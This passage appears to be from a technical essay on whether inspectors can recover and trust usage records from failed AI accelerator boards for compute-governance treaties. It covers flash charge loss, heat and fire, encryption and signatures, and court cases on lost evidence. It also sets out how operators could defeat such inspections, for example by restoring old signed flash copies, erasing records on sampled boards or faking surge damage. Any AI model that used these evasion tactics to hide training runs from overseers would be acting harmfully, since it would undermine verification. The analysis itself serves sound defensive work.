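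An experiment at very low temperatures shows that a single activation energy can be misleading. Refaldi, Malavena and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Widely Distributed Time Constants in the Vertical Charge Loss*, wrote and stored data in 3D test cells at 27 °C, then repeated both steps at −258 °C. The cells lost charge at almost the same rate in both tests, as if the activation energy were near zero.

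The researchers then wrote data at 27 °C and cooled the cells afterward. This time the loss stopped almost completely, and it resumed when they warmed the cells again. They propose that electrons sit in traps with widely different escape times, and that the temperature during writing determines which traps they fill. Hot-air removal resembles this second test because the chip changes temperature after the data is written. The near-zero result is therefore not evidence that heating is harmless.

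It does suggest that a laboratory should keep a dead board cool and dry while it waits. Luo and colleagues found a similar effect at ordinary temperatures, with charge loss in 3D NAND 58 percent slower at 0 °C than at 70 °C. But they tested nothing hotter than 70 °C, and the model's data stopped at 200 °C, so neither study shows how many pages of a 3D chip would survive removal at 250 °C.

Ray found that heating 3D chips that were past their rated life restored about 30 percent of their endurance and made them hold new data better. The heating doesn't recover old data, so an examiner shouldn't try to repair a chip this way before reading it.

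### What carries over to a small NOR chip?

The record an inspector most wants from an accelerator board is probably in NOR flash, which neither the planar nor the 3D experiments tested. NOR cells also hold trapped charge and lose it faster when hot or worn, but the percentages from those experiments don't apply to them. NOR cells are usually larger than NAND cells and normally store one bit each, so they can lose much more charge before a bit changes.

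Manufacturers commonly rate serial NOR flash for 100,000 rewrite cycles and 20 years of data retention. These are ratings for healthy chips, not measurements from dead accelerator boards, but they suggest that two years in storage is unlikely to be why an InfoROM is unreadable.

Ordinary manufacturing suggests that NOR chips usually keep their data through the heat of removal. Electronics factories often load firmware into these chips before soldering them to boards in an oven, at about the temperature a laboratory uses to remove them. If this heat routinely corrupted the firmware, new boards would fail to start. In the NAND experiment, the blocks with 10 rewrite cycles are the closest match to a rarely rewritten record. At most 0.7 percent of their pages failed after four weeks and heating, even with two bits per cell.

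How often the driver rewrites the InfoROM is uncertain. Writing once an hour for five years would total about 44,000 writes, less than half the typical rating of 100,000, even if every write used the same cells. Writing once a minute would exceed that rating in ten weeks, so a driver that saved this often would need to spread the writes across the chip. The hourly counter that O'Gara and colleagues propose would stay within the rating for more than a decade.

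Long gaps between writes may also help. In the 3D NAND tests, charge loss was 40 percent slower when Luo and colleagues waited 137 minutes between rewrites instead of one minute, because some of the stray electrons in the oxide had time to escape. If NOR cells recover in a similar way, updating a record every few hours would wear them less than the same number of writes in quick succession.

A small NOR chip also has some disadvantages. It often has little or no error correction, so a single leaking cell can make a checksum fail. It usually lacks read-retry commands, though an examiner might get a similar effect by reading the chip at slightly different supply voltages within its allowed range.

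The direction of leakage can help to interpret a damaged number. In NOR flash, an empty cell normally reads as 1 and a charged cell as 0, so leakage turns zeros into ones. If the driver stores the running time as a plain binary number, decay would make it too high. In the earlier example of 18 million seconds, one flipped bit near the top of the 32-bit number would add an implausible 34 years. This leakage could not make a heavily used board look new, which is one clue for telling decay from deliberate erasure. *Bit errors as a source of forensic information in NAND flash memory* (2017) suggests that the number of errors may also indicate how long a chip has stored its data.

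### How hot did the chip get in a fire?

A fire can destroy the record in a flash chip without visibly breaking the chip. The damage depends on the temperature of the memory itself, which may be much lower than that of the flames. A power component can burn a hole in one corner of a board while a flash chip several centimeters away stays below 100 °C. One day at 100 °C ages the stored data as much as about 15 years at 25 °C under the 1.1 eV formula, or less than a year and a half with 0.8 eV. A lightly used NOR chip should retain its data for either length of time.

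The solder shows roughly how hot each part of the board got. It is fully liquid at about 220 °C, so a chip that has slid out of place or fallen off suggests that its part of the board got at least that hot. If the joints around the flash chip never melted, the chip probably stayed cooler than it would during hot-air removal.

Damage also depends on how long the heat lasted, which a laboratory can't determine from unmelted solder. By the formula, an hour at 220 °C causes about seven times as much aging as two minutes at 250 °C, so a slow fire could do more damage than removing the chip, without fully melting the solder. A laboratory might estimate the duration from the fire service's report or from temperature sensors elsewhere in the room.

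A fully developed room fire can exceed 600 °C. A chip that stayed at that temperature for more than a few moments would lose its plastic package and almost certainly its stored charge, leaving no data to recover with a microscope. An accelerator's large metal heat sink might slow the heating. If an operator blames a fire for lost records, the laboratory should still examine the flash chip, since a scorched board doesn't prove that the memory got hot enough to lose its data.

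### Water and salt

Salt water damages a board's connections more than fresh water does because it conducts electricity better and speeds up corrosion. A powered board that gets wet may fail within seconds while its InfoROM stays intact, but corrosion may then eat away the flash chip's contacts over the following weeks.

The EgyptAir recorders are the best evidence that data can survive seawater, although their memory boards had a silicone coating that accelerator boards lack. A laboratory would probably need to rinse off the salt with clean water and dry the board before powering it on.

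Warmth dries a board but also speeds up charge loss. By the 1.1 eV formula, drying one EgyptAir memory board for eight hours at 60 °C caused as much charge loss as 30 days at 25 °C, and drying another for 40 hours at 90 °C caused as much as about ten years at 25 °C. Investigators could still read both boards. A laboratory that isn't in a hurry can dry a board more gently, but it should still dry the board before using hot air. Ence's laboratory first warmed each chip to about 82 °C to drive out moisture.

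### Cracks

A crack in a chip's plastic package can break one of the fine wires that connect the silicon to the outside, even if the crack doesn't reach the silicon. The chip then stops responding, but every cell keeps its charge. A skilled laboratory may be able to open the package and make a new connection.

If the silicon itself cracks, what survives depends on where the crack is. Each cell stores its charge separately, in its own layer of insulation, so a crack directly damages only the cells it passes through. A break in the circuits that select and read the cells can do more harm, because it can cut off a whole region or the entire chip. The airbag controller's memory had this kind of damage, and investigators still recovered all its data by imaging the cells.

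The InfoROM would occupy only 1.6 percent of the memory on a chip like the GTX 1650 Super's, so a single crack could easily miss it. Reading it would then depend on whether a microscope could still detect the charge in such small cells, which no one can judge from the crack alone.

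## Can recovered data be decrypted and trusted when the processor is dead?

Copying all the data from a dead board's flash may not give an inspector a useful record. If the accelerator encrypted the data, someone needs the key to read it. Even if the data is readable, the inspector needs to know that the accelerator wrote it and that nobody changed it afterward. Encryption mainly keeps a record secret, while signatures and check codes help show that it's genuine, and a designer can include either without the other.

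Suppose the board from the earlier example recorded 18 million seconds of running time before it died, and the operator then changes the number to 1.8 million, recalculates the checksum and hands the board to the inspector. Whether the inspector can detect the change depends on how the designer protected the record and which chips still work.

### Keys that never leave a chip

Encryption uses a key to turn data into what looks like random noise. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A million processors that each tried 10¹⁵ keys a second would need more than 10⁴⁸ years to try them all, so a laboratory has to recover the key from where the designer stored it. Designers often store it inside a chip so that a thief who removes the memory can't read the data, and a laboratory with a dead board faces much the same obstacle.

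Some phones and laptops tie stored data to a single chip. Apple (2026) describes a secret key that the main chip of an iPhone or recent Mac generates during manufacturing and burns into its own fuses. Neither Apple nor its suppliers can see or store this key. Software can use it to encrypt or decrypt but can't read it, and debugging ports don't reach it. The keys that protect the user's files depend on it, so the files become inaccessible if someone moves the internal SSD to another device. If the main chip dies, even a perfect copy of the flash stays unreadable, and Apple has no key to give an investigator.

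Some devices need two working chips to decrypt their data. MacRumors' *Apple Made Sudden Security Changes to its Chips in Fall 2020* (2021) quotes Apple's description of a separate secure storage chip, which holds random data needed to unlock the user's files. The main chip must combine the passcode with its own fused key to access that data. An accelerator that split its secrets this way between the die and a separate security chip would lose its record if either failed.

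Google has required Android phones to encrypt files since Android 10, and Fukami writes that a copy of the memory alone no longer gives meaningful results on major smartphones. Phone examiners now repair the phone or move its original chips to a working board because, as Song and colleagues confirmed, a replacement security chip doesn't contain the original's secrets.

Self-encrypting SSDs cause a similar problem. The drive's controller encrypts everything it writes, often even if the owner never set a password, and it usually holds the key or a secret needed to unlock the key, so repair firms try to revive the controller before they remove the flash. The full snapshots in Shavit's scheme might be on drives like these, in which case a dead drive controller could make them unreadable even if the accelerator is fine. Not every drive works this way, as Apple's encryption doesn't cover USB drives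 or the storage cards that owners can add to a 2019 Mac Pro.

Hardware-bound keys also make data easy to destroy. Apple uses a "media key" for this purpose, and wiping it blocks access to the encrypted data on the device. An operator could instantly make a terabyte of logs unreadable in the same way, without physically damaging the flash.

Researchers have sometimes extracted secret keys from chips or bypassed the checks that depend on them, but an inspector can't count on this for any particular accelerator.

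### Signatures and check codes

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The chip computes a hash of the record, uses its private key to turn the hash into a signature, and stores the signature beside the record. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the record, but can't use that key to make a new signature. If the operator changes 18 million to 1.8 million in the record, the hash changes and the old signature no longer matches.

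An inspector can still verify a record's signature after the die fails. The private key is gone, so the chip can't sign anything new, but verification requires only the record, its signature, the public key and good reason to believe that the public key belonged to this accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the public keys in a registry linked to ownership records.

The H100 shows why someone should save the public key in advance. It can sign reports about its own firmware, which is called attestation. A certificate, a signed statement of who owns a public key, links the reporting key to the GPU, and a chain of further certificates leads back to NVIDIA. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) found five certificates in this chain. Three come with the driver, but the two that identify the individual GPU come from the GPU itself, which can't supply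 them once it's dead.

The H100 also derives its signing key partly from measurements of its firmware, so a firmware update would presumably give it a new key. An inspector would then need the certificate that was current when the GPU signed each record.

A check code, or message authentication code, is a short code that the chip computes from the record and a secret key. To verify it, someone with the same key repeats the calculation and compares the results.

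NVIDIA's GPUs use check codes in confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the receiver of each message calculates the code with its own copy of the key. They call the code a digital signature, which is confusing because no public key can check it. The GPU destroys these keys when it resets, so a record protected with one could not be verified after an ordinary restart. A stored record would need a permanent key.

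If the only copy of that key was on the die, an inspector with a dead board can read the running time and the check code but can't tell whether they match. The chipmaker or the inspector could keep a second copy, but anyone who has the key to check codes can also forge them. An operator accused of cheating could then claim that the inspector made up the record.

Signatures avoid this dispute if the chip generates its own keys and never releases the private one. O'Gara and colleagues consider this safer than generating the keys elsewhere, copying them in and deleting the originals. Because there is no backup, the keys are lost if the die fails. Losing a signing key does no harm to existing records, but losing an encryption key or a check-code key means that the records relying on it can never be decrypted or checked.

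A valid signature doesn't prove that the signed numbers were right. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a security module's output is only as trustworthy as its input. If a modified driver reported half the true running time, the chip would sign the wrong number and the signature would still be valid.

### When a few bits have leaked

A signature or check code fails if even one bit of the record changes. Flash memory loses bits with age and heat, so a failed check alone doesn't show whether someone tampered with the record or a cell lost its charge. But if only a few bits are wrong, a laboratory can search for them.

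A year of hashes in Shavit's example takes up 1,184 bytes. A signature of a common type, which NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists for some of its network switch hardware, adds 96 bytes, for a total of 10,240 bits. Leakage in NOR flash normally turns zeros into ones, so only the bits that now read as 1 are suspect, which is about half of the total, or 5,120.

The laboratory changes one suspect bit back to 0, checks the signature, and moves on to the next bit if the check fails. At 1,000 checks a second, testing every suspect bit takes about five seconds. If two bits are wrong, there are about 13 million pairs to try, which takes less than four hours. Three wrong bits would take up to 260 days on one processor, though many processors could share the work. A version that passes is almost certainly the original, since the chance of a wrong version passing is negligible.

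The same method could recover the true running time if the operator changed only that 32-bit value and left the signature alone. The inspector could test all 4.3 billion possible values against the signature. Fifty processors would finish in about a day and find the original value of 18 million. A more careful operator would also erase the signature, leaving the inspector nothing to test the values against.

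For check codes, the search works only if someone still has the key. An error does the most damage in the stored copy of an encrypted key, where one wrong bit can make everything the key protects unreadable.

### Four ways to protect a record

The table compares four designs under three assumptions: the flash chip survives, each secret key exists in only one chip, and the inspector saved the public key in advance. "Security chip" means a separate chip on the board, such as an external root of trust.

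| Design | After the die fails | After the security chip fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Can read everything. Can verify it only by comparison with other records | Same |
| Plain text with a signature | Can read everything and verify that the accelerator signed it | Same |
| Plain text with a secret-key check code | Can read everything. Can verify it only if the key is in the security chip and that chip still responds | Can read everything. Can verify it only if the key is in the die and the die can still start |
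| Encrypted | Can read nothing if the key was in the die. If it's in the security chip, that chip may be able to decrypt the record | Can read nothing if the key was in the security chip. If it's in the die, the record is readable once the die can start |

Only the signed design gives an inspector a record they can both read and trust after either failure. Its drawback is that anyone who gets hold of the flash chip can read the record. That may not matter for a lifetime total, but a detailed log could reveal when a company was training a model.

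Encryption doesn't always show that a record is genuine, because only some methods automatically add a check code. A designer who wants to keep a record secret and also prove it is genuine can sign it and then encrypt it, but the inspector must then decrypt it before checking the signature.

The last column also depends on whether the die can start without the security chip. If the security chip normally starts first and checks the firmware, its failure might stop a healthy die from starting. Moving the die to another board might not help if components are paired so that they don't work in new combinations, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest. Pairing would make it harder to build unauthorized systems from spare parts, but it would also make it harder for a laboratory to recover a record.

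### Old copies with valid signatures

Even if records are signed, an operator could restore an old copy of the flash. Suppose that in January the operator copies the flash of an accelerator that has just signed a running time of 5 million seconds. By June the total is 18 million. The operator writes the January copy back to the flash and then destroys the die. The laboratory finds a record of 5 million seconds with a valid signature, because the chip signed that number in January.

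An inspector can check that a working chip's record is current by sending the chip a random number, called a nonce, which it signs along with the record. An old signed copy can't contain a nonce that the inspector has just chosen. NVIDIA uses nonces this way when it checks the firmware on its switches. A dead chip can't sign a new nonce, so any proof that its record is recent has to date from before the failure.

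A monotonic counter, which can't go backward, gives some protection against someone restoring an old copy. The chip numbers each update and keeps the latest number in the counter, so it can detect a mismatch the next time it starts. But the chip in the January example never starts again, and a counter inside the dead die is as hard to read as the key. A counter in a separate security chip might still be readable. MacRumors describes a small counter of this kind in Apple's secure storage chip, stored alongside a maximum number of passcode attempts.

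Confidential computing also uses counters. The sender and receiver each count messages, so a repeated message fails because the receiver's count has already advanced. This protects data traveling between two running processors, but not a record stored in a dead processor's flash.

The inspector's best protection is an acknowledgment from outside the board, as in the server version of Shavit's scheme. The server would also record the number of each update. If the server acknowledged update 412 on 3 June and the dead board's flash holds update 397, the flash copy is out of date.

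If accelerators report once a week, a stale copy can omit at most the work done since the last acknowledgment. An H100 can perform about 6 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, which is 0.006 percent of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. An operator would therefore have to hide a full week of work on more than 16,000 boards to reach the threshold. Daily reports would cut the work each board could hide to a seventh.

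### Roots of trust on Hopper and Blackwell

A root of trust is the component a system relies on to start its chain of security checks. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have one inside the die, called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). According to the Linux kernel documentation, the FSP starts from permanent code as soon as the GPU has power. It checks the signature on the next piece of firmware, which then checks and loads the software for the GPU System Processor.

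The die also holds the GPU's secret identity key. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a private signing key that the manufacturer fuses into the Blackwell GPU and that is never exposed to software, firmware or the server.

Public accounts differ on which processor signs the attestation report. Gu and colleagues found that it is the FSP in an NVIDIA talk but SEC2, another security processor, in NVIDIA's patents. In the forum thread about the H100's security processors, a reply describes the GPU System Processor doing the signing. All three are on the die, so if the die is dead, the GPU can't sign a report for an inspector, whichever account is correct.

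A Dell support article lists firmware for the H100 SXM5's external root of trust, which runs on a Microchip CEC1736 controller. If this separate chip still works after the GPU dies, it might be able to sign a hash of the firmware in the flash. A laboratory could compare that hash with a hash of its own copy to confirm that it had read that part of the flash correctly.

An inspector would have to rely on NVIDIA to vouch for such a report. NVIDIA issues the certificates for its external roots of trust and doesn't support certificates from anyone else (NVIDIA, 2026), so a regulator couldn't install its own.

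These reports also seem to leave out usage data such as running time. An H100 attestation report has room for 64 measurements, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. Software compares these measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. Running time is different on every board and keeps changing, so it could not have a fixed reference value.

According to a reply in another NVIDIA forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU signs measurements of its fuses, the firmware in its flash and the firmware that the driver loads. NVIDIA's attestation doesn't directly check the driver running on the server, although that driver saves the black-box data. A valid attestation report would therefore not rule out that someone had modified the driver to record less running time.

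Confidential computing could also leave an inspector with fewer copies of usage records elsewhere. In this mode, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs give the management controller only anonymous information about the card's health and turn off the JTAG debugging port. An operator could have good commercial reasons to use confidential computing, since it protects customers' data and models.

### Is the InfoROM encrypted or signed?

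NVIDIA hasn't published enough to show whether data recovered from the InfoROM of a dead GPU can be decrypted and trusted. NVIDIA's *cuda.core.system.InforomInfo* describes a function that reads the InfoROM from flash and verifies its checksums, but it doesn't mention a signature or encryption. A separate configuration checksum lets an administrator compare the power and error-correction settings of two GPUs, but it doesn't cover the black-box object. This suggests that the data is stored as plain text without a signature, which is the weakest of the four designs for proving that a record is genuine and one of the easiest to read after a failure. But the hardware could decrypt or check the data without the reference mentioning it.

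Some evidence suggests that the InfoROM is outside the die. Gu and colleagues report that the GPU can store its confidential-computing setting in an attached EEPROM, a type of nonvolatile memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the persistent value of the same setting is in the InfoROM. If the EEPROM and the InfoROM are the same memory, a laboratory could reach it without a working die.

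The kernel documentation also describes the driver using the FSP to read and change these persistent settings. The FSP could therefore control who may write to at least part of the InfoROM, but it's unclear whether updates to the running time go through it too. It's also unclear whether anything prevents an operator from restoring an old copy of the InfoROM. NVIDIA does limit such rollbacks for firmware. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns confidential-computing users that they can't return to version 1.7.1 or earlier after installing Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later. No public document describes a similar limit for usage data.

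A laboratory could settle much of this with a working board. It could note the running time that NVIDIA's software reports, copy the flash and search the copy for that number. A running time of 18,000,000 seconds, for example, would normally appear in a memory-viewing tool as 0112A880, in hexadecimal. If the number appears in the flash and is higher in a second copy made a day later, the running time is stored unencrypted. If the only part that changes looks random, the GPU probably encrypts the running time.

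The laboratory could test for a signature or check code by changing the number on a spare board, correcting the checksum and seeing whether the driver accepts the altered data. If it does, an inspector shouldn't trust an InfoROM reading from a dead board without other evidence. Nobody seems to have published either test for an H100 or a Blackwell GPU.

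## What does a failed board show about a claim that its logs were lost?

When a board fails, the driver can no longer read its usage record, but the record is probably in a flash chip that most failures don't damage, so a laboratory may still be able to read it. An operator who reports a lost log therefore needs to explain separately why the flash chip can't be read. A surge or fire may have damaged the chip, or the failed die may have held the only key to its data. Each of these should leave traces on the board or in other machines' logs, and a laboratory can look for them.

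This works only if the operator still has the board. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty limiting the size of training runs. The draft counts broken chips as working chips until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction, and it forbids destroying them without oversight. Under such a rule, an operator who threw away a dead board would be in breach, whatever its log contained.

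### What each explanation should leave behind

The table covers records stored in a flash chip outside the die. Its entries follow from how the parts work. Nobody seems to have published tests of surge or fire damage to the records on accelerator boards.

| Operator's explanation | Traces to expect if it's true | Traces that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The die is dead | The die won't start even with good power and connectors. The flash chip responds to a reader, and its record ends near the reported failure | The die starts in another server. The flash chip is blank, or its record continues past the reported failure |
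| A power surge destroyed the record | Burnt or shorted parts on a path from the power input to the flash chip. The chip doesn't respond or draws abnormal current | The parts on that path are intact. The flash chip responds normally but is blank |
| The board overheated | Temperature warnings in the server's logs, or a failed fan or pump. Scattered wrong bits across the whole flash chip | Normal temperatures until the end. The firmware in the same chip is perfect but the record is missing |
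| The store was corrupted | Driver warnings from before the inspector chose the board. Mostly readable data with a few wrong bits or a half-written object | No earlier warnings. Whole blocks are blank, or the checksums are valid but the running time is implausibly low |
| A fire destroyed the record | Alarms, a fire-service report and damage to nearby boards. Melted solder around the flash chip | Scorching on one board only. Unmelted solder around a blank flash chip |
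| The record is encrypted and the key is gone | Random-looking data, on this board and on working boards of the same model. The key was in a die that won't start | Working boards of the same model store plain text. The key is in a security chip that still responds, or someone wiped it |

A dead die is the weakest of these explanations, because if only the die failed, the laboratory should still be able to read the record from the flash chip. An operator who offers no other explanation cannot account for a blank chip.

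The recovered running time can also contradict the operator's dates. If a new board went into service on 1 January and failed on 1 March, it can't have run for more than 1,416 hours. A reading of 5,000 hours would mean it was in use before 1 January or after 1 March.

An operator could deliberately create some of the expected signs of an accident. For example, connecting a flash chip to the board's full input voltage would destroy it much as an accidental surge would. A surge in the building's supply would probably affect other equipment too, so the inspector can ask what happened to the neighboring servers. But a failed power stage might accidentally damage only one board, and the laboratory would then have to check whether the current could have reached the flash chip.

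Evidence from outside the board is harder to fake if the operator doesn't control it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests one possible source, the electric current a GPU draws. The verifier records the current during the permitted work, fits a model to those recordings alone, and then checks whether later recordings match it. The recordings would survive the board's failure. As the paper notes, they would be much less useful if the operator had secretly trained a model while the verifier was recording the permitted work.

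### Leaked charge and erased blocks

If the flash chip responds but the record is missing, the pattern of the remaining bits can help show whether the record was lost because charge leaked away or because it was erased.

Leakage is uneven because, as Fukami and colleagues explain, each cell's voltage shift depends on the age of its data, activity in neighboring cells and small manufacturing differences. The errors are therefore scattered, and most bits usually survive. A record damaged by leakage should still contain recognizable fragments, such as most of a serial number, even though its checksum fails.

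An erase clears a whole block of cells at once. In NOR flash, the block then reads as all ones from one edge to the other, while the blocks on either side may be intact.

If the record shares a chip with the GPU's firmware, the laboratory can use the firmware as a control by comparing it with NVIDIA's published version and counting the wrong bits. If half the bits on a one-megabyte chip are zeros, about 4.2 million cells hold charge that could leak. If all of those still read correctly, the share of leaking cells is very probably below one in a million. A 16-kilobyte InfoROM might have about 65,000 charged cells, so at that rate the laboratory would expect no errors in it.

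The driver rewrites the InfoROM more often than the firmware, so the InfoROM's cells are more worn and may lose charge faster. That could explain some wrong bits in the InfoROM, but is unlikely to explain a completely blank one when the firmware has no errors. That combination points to an erase.

A record can be erased by accident. Flash memory must erase a block before writing new data there, so a power failure between the two steps leaves the block blank. Suppose the driver updates the record once an hour and each update leaves a gap of half a second. A power failure at a random moment would have about a 1 in 7,200 chance of hitting that gap. The real odds could be higher, because a failing GPU produces errors for the driver to record just before the power goes. They could also be close to zero if the driver writes each new copy before erasing the old one. NVIDIA doesn't seem to have published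 which method it uses.

Extreme heat can also make leakage indistinguishable from erasure, because a chip that stays hot until every cell has lost its charge reads as blank whether or not someone erased it first. The firmware would be blank too, and the package and solder would show signs of the heat. A laboratory might therefore have no way to detect that an operator erased a record before burning the board.

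Milder heat causes scattered errors that look the same whether a fan broke or someone used a heat gun. The cells can show roughly how much charge they lost, but not why they were heated.

### How courts infer intent from broken devices

Courts often have to decide whether someone lost evidence on purpose. There seems to be no guidance on deciding this for accelerators, but cases about phones and laptops involve similar questions.

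In the English High Court libel case *Vardy v Rooney* (2022), messages between the claimant, Rebekah Vardy, and her agent, Caroline Watt, were important evidence. Vardy said that her laptop crashed while she was sending the messages to her lawyers, and that the chat then disappeared from her phone.

An expert for the other side explained that in this kind of transfer, WhatsApp first packages the chat into a file on the laptop, and the laptop then uploads the file without contacting WhatsApp again. A crash during the upload therefore could not have deleted the chat. Corruption was also a poor explanation, because WhatsApp kept all the messages in one database, and corruption would have stopped the whole account from working instead of removing particular chats. Vardy's own expert found the loss surprising but would not say that manual deletion was the most likely cause. The judge accepted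 the explanation from the other side's expert. An inspector can reason the same way when a dead die is blamed for a blank flash chip, because a fault in the die could not have reached the data on the chip.

Vardy had also disposed of the laptop after being told to preserve everything, and said it was damaged beyond repair. Both experts agreed that they could have examined it forensically even if it no longer worked normally.

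Watt said she had accidentally dropped her phone into the sea in August 2021, the same month a court ordered its inspection. The judge called the timing "striking". The full chat was unavailable only because both women had lost their copies, which the judge considered even less likely than either loss alone. The High Court found it likely that Vardy had deleted the chat deliberately and that Watt had dropped the phone deliberately. It then drew adverse inferences, meaning it counted the missing evidence against Vardy. Watt was never cross-examined about the phone, and her husband still calls its loss a "simple accident", according to The Press and Journal.

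The judge relied on an earlier case about the Atlantik Confidence, a ship that sank off Oman in 2013. *The curious incident of the phone lost at sea*, a commentary by the law firm Hausfeld, compares the two cases. The ship's owners blamed an accidental fire, followed by accidental flooding of the engine room and then of the tanks. The court said one improbable event would not be enough to reject their account, but three in quick succession were hard to accept.

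An inspector might find that a board is dead, a flash chip is blank and a server log is missing. The combination is suspicious if these losses had separate causes, but they should count as a single event if one documented fire caused all three.

US federal courts set a higher bar for lost electronic evidence. Under Rule 37(e), they can draw an adverse inference only if a party specifically intended to deprive the other side of the information (Allman, 2024). According to the official note on the rule, reproduced by the legal blog e-Discovery Team, the rule doesn't apply if data is lost despite reasonable steps to preserve it. The examples include a flooded computer room and a failed cloud service. *Amended Rule 37(e)*, a commentary on the rule, adds that even a finding of intent doesn't by itself justify harsh sanctions.

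A regulator or treaty body could choose a different standard. Shavit suggests that an operator's refusal to comply with verification should indicate guilt, as in a financial audit. But an operator who promptly hands over a dead board and answers questions about it has not refused to comply.

### How suspicious is one unreadable record?

Bayes' theorem combines how common concealment is with how often concealments and honest failures each leave an unreadable record. Suppose that 1 percent of reported board failures are concealments, and that 90 percent of concealments and 5 percent of honest failures leave a record that a laboratory can't read. These figures are invented because nobody has published real ones.

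Among 10,000 reported failures, 100 would be concealment, and 90 of those would have unreadable records. The other 9,900 would be honest, and 495 of those would have unreadable records. The probability that an unreadable record comes from concealment is therefore

90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4 percent.

The unreadable record raises the probability of concealment from 1 percent to about 15 percent, so about 85 percent of operators with unreadable records would still be honest. The next table changes one input at a time.

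| Input changed | New value | Probability of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15% |
| Share of cases that are concealment (1%) | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| | 10% | 67% |
| Honest failures with unreadable records (5%) | 0.5% | 65% |
| | 50% | 1.8% |
| Concealments with unreadable records (90%) | 50% | 9% |
| | 100% | 17% |

The 90 percent figure matters least. Tenfold changes in the other two have almost equal effects, but the share of cases that are concealment probably matters most in practice, because an inspector cannot measure it directly and might reasonably put it anywhere between one in a thousand and one in ten.

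A laboratory could measure how often honest failures destroy logs by reading boards whose failures nobody disputes. If it read 60 boards and every record was intact, the true rate would very probably be below 5 percent. Showing that the rate was below 0.5 percent would take about 600 boards, all with intact records.

An inspector can learn more from the cause of the loss than from the fact that the record is unreadable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an erased record beside intact firmware appears in one in 1,000 genuine failures and in half of concealments. Finding this pattern would raise the probability of concealment from 1 percent to about 83 percent.

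A second unreadable board also adds evidence if the two failures were independent. If an operator's only two failed boards both had unreadable records, the original figures would put the probability of concealment at about 77 percent. If the same fire damaged both boards, the second adds almost no evidence. The total number of failures also matters, because an honest operator with 40 dead boards should expect about two unreadable records.

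### What random losses cost an inspector

An inspector who checks a random sample of accelerators can make up for some unreadable records by checking more boards. Shavit gives a formula for the number to sample in each inspection period:

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × Tₘ / T

Here p is the desired probability of catching a forbidden training run, and H is the size of the run in operations. Each accelerator performs a operations per day, the operator owns C accelerators, and the run lasts T days. Each accelerator saves f snapshots per day on average, and an inspection period lasts Tₘ days.

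A run of this size needs at least H/aT accelerators, so H/aTC is the chance that a randomly chosen one took part. The term 1 − e^(−fTₘ) is the chance that it saved at least one snapshot during the period. Snapshots from the first H operations aren't incriminating, because the operator could have stopped at the limit, so the guarantee covers runs that continue for at least another H operations.

Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s and a limit of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about the EU's threshold. Performing that many operations in a year takes at least 314 H100s. To have a 90 percent chance of detection with 0.1 snapshots a day and monthly inspections, the inspector needs to sample 771 boards a year.

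Now suppose that a random share q of boards have unreadable records. To the inspector, each of these is like a board that happened to save no snapshot. The chance of finding a snapshot on any one board falls by a factor of 1 − q, so the formula becomes

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (1 − q) × (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × Tₘ / T

The logarithm in the denominator has the form ln(1 − x), where x is about 0.003 in this example. When x is this small, ln(1 − x) is almost exactly −x, so if a fraction q of boards is unreadable, the sample grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − q). If 5 percent are unreadable, the inspector needs about 5 percent more boards, or 811 instead of 771. If half are unreadable, the number doubles to about 1,540.

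In practice, honest failures would probably require far fewer extra boards, because q is a share of all boards, not just dead ones. Engineers replaced about 0.4 percent of the A100s on the Delta supercomputer each year. If 5 percent of those replaced boards had unreadable records, q would be 0.02 percent, and the inspector would need less than one extra board a year.

### When the operator chooses which records to lose

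The correction fails if the operator chooses which records become unreadable. In the example, the operator could destroy the records of all 314 boards used for the forbidden run. Only 0.3 percent of the 100,000 boards would then be unreadable, so the corrected formula would add two or three boards to the sample. But even a much larger sample could not contain a readable snapshot from the run.

The inspector can still catch this operator by investigating unreadable boards. A random sample of 771 has about a 91 percent chance of including at least one of the 314. The total number of failures would also be suspicious. At Delta's replacement rate, 100,000 accelerators would have about 400 genuine failures a year, and about 20 of those would have unreadable records under the invented 5 percent figure, so an extra 314 would be very hard to explain by chance. Shavit proposes an investigation if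 one owner loses many chips or reports them destroyed beyond recognition.

A more patient operator would wait until the inspector had picked the sample. On average, only two or three of the 771 sampled boards would have taken part in the run, so the operator would have to destroy only the records on those boards. Two or three more unreadable boards could easily go unnoticed among 20.

The timing of failures could reveal that the operator caused them. Suppose the inspector gives a week's notice before inspecting each board. At Delta's replacement rate, the chance that any of the 771 would fail by accident during its notice week is about 6 percent a year. Two or three such failures in one year would be suspicious for the same reason as a phone lost in the month of a court order. Shorter notice would make a coincidence even less likely and give the operator less time to act.

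The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe depends only on how many chip-hours are unverified, so the inspector doesn't have to judge intent. The inspector can assume that every unreadable board spent all its missing time on a forbidden run at full speed. Twenty H100s, each missing a year of records, could have done about 6 percent of a run of 10²⁵ operations, so an operator who could account for everything else would pass.

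This becomes harder if the limit is lower or there are more accelerators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the same 20 boards could have done 63 percent of a run that size. If one body oversaw ten million accelerators worldwide, about 2,000 boards a year would have genuine failures that left their records unreadable. In the worst case, those boards together could have completed six training runs of 10²⁵ operations.

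The inspector would then need other evidence that records hadn't disappeared selectively. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses the similar risk that an operator might delete or hide certificates of what its chips ran. It suggests occasional challenges, electronic measurements or tamper-evident cameras to check that a chip stays connected once monitoring begins.

### The operator's side

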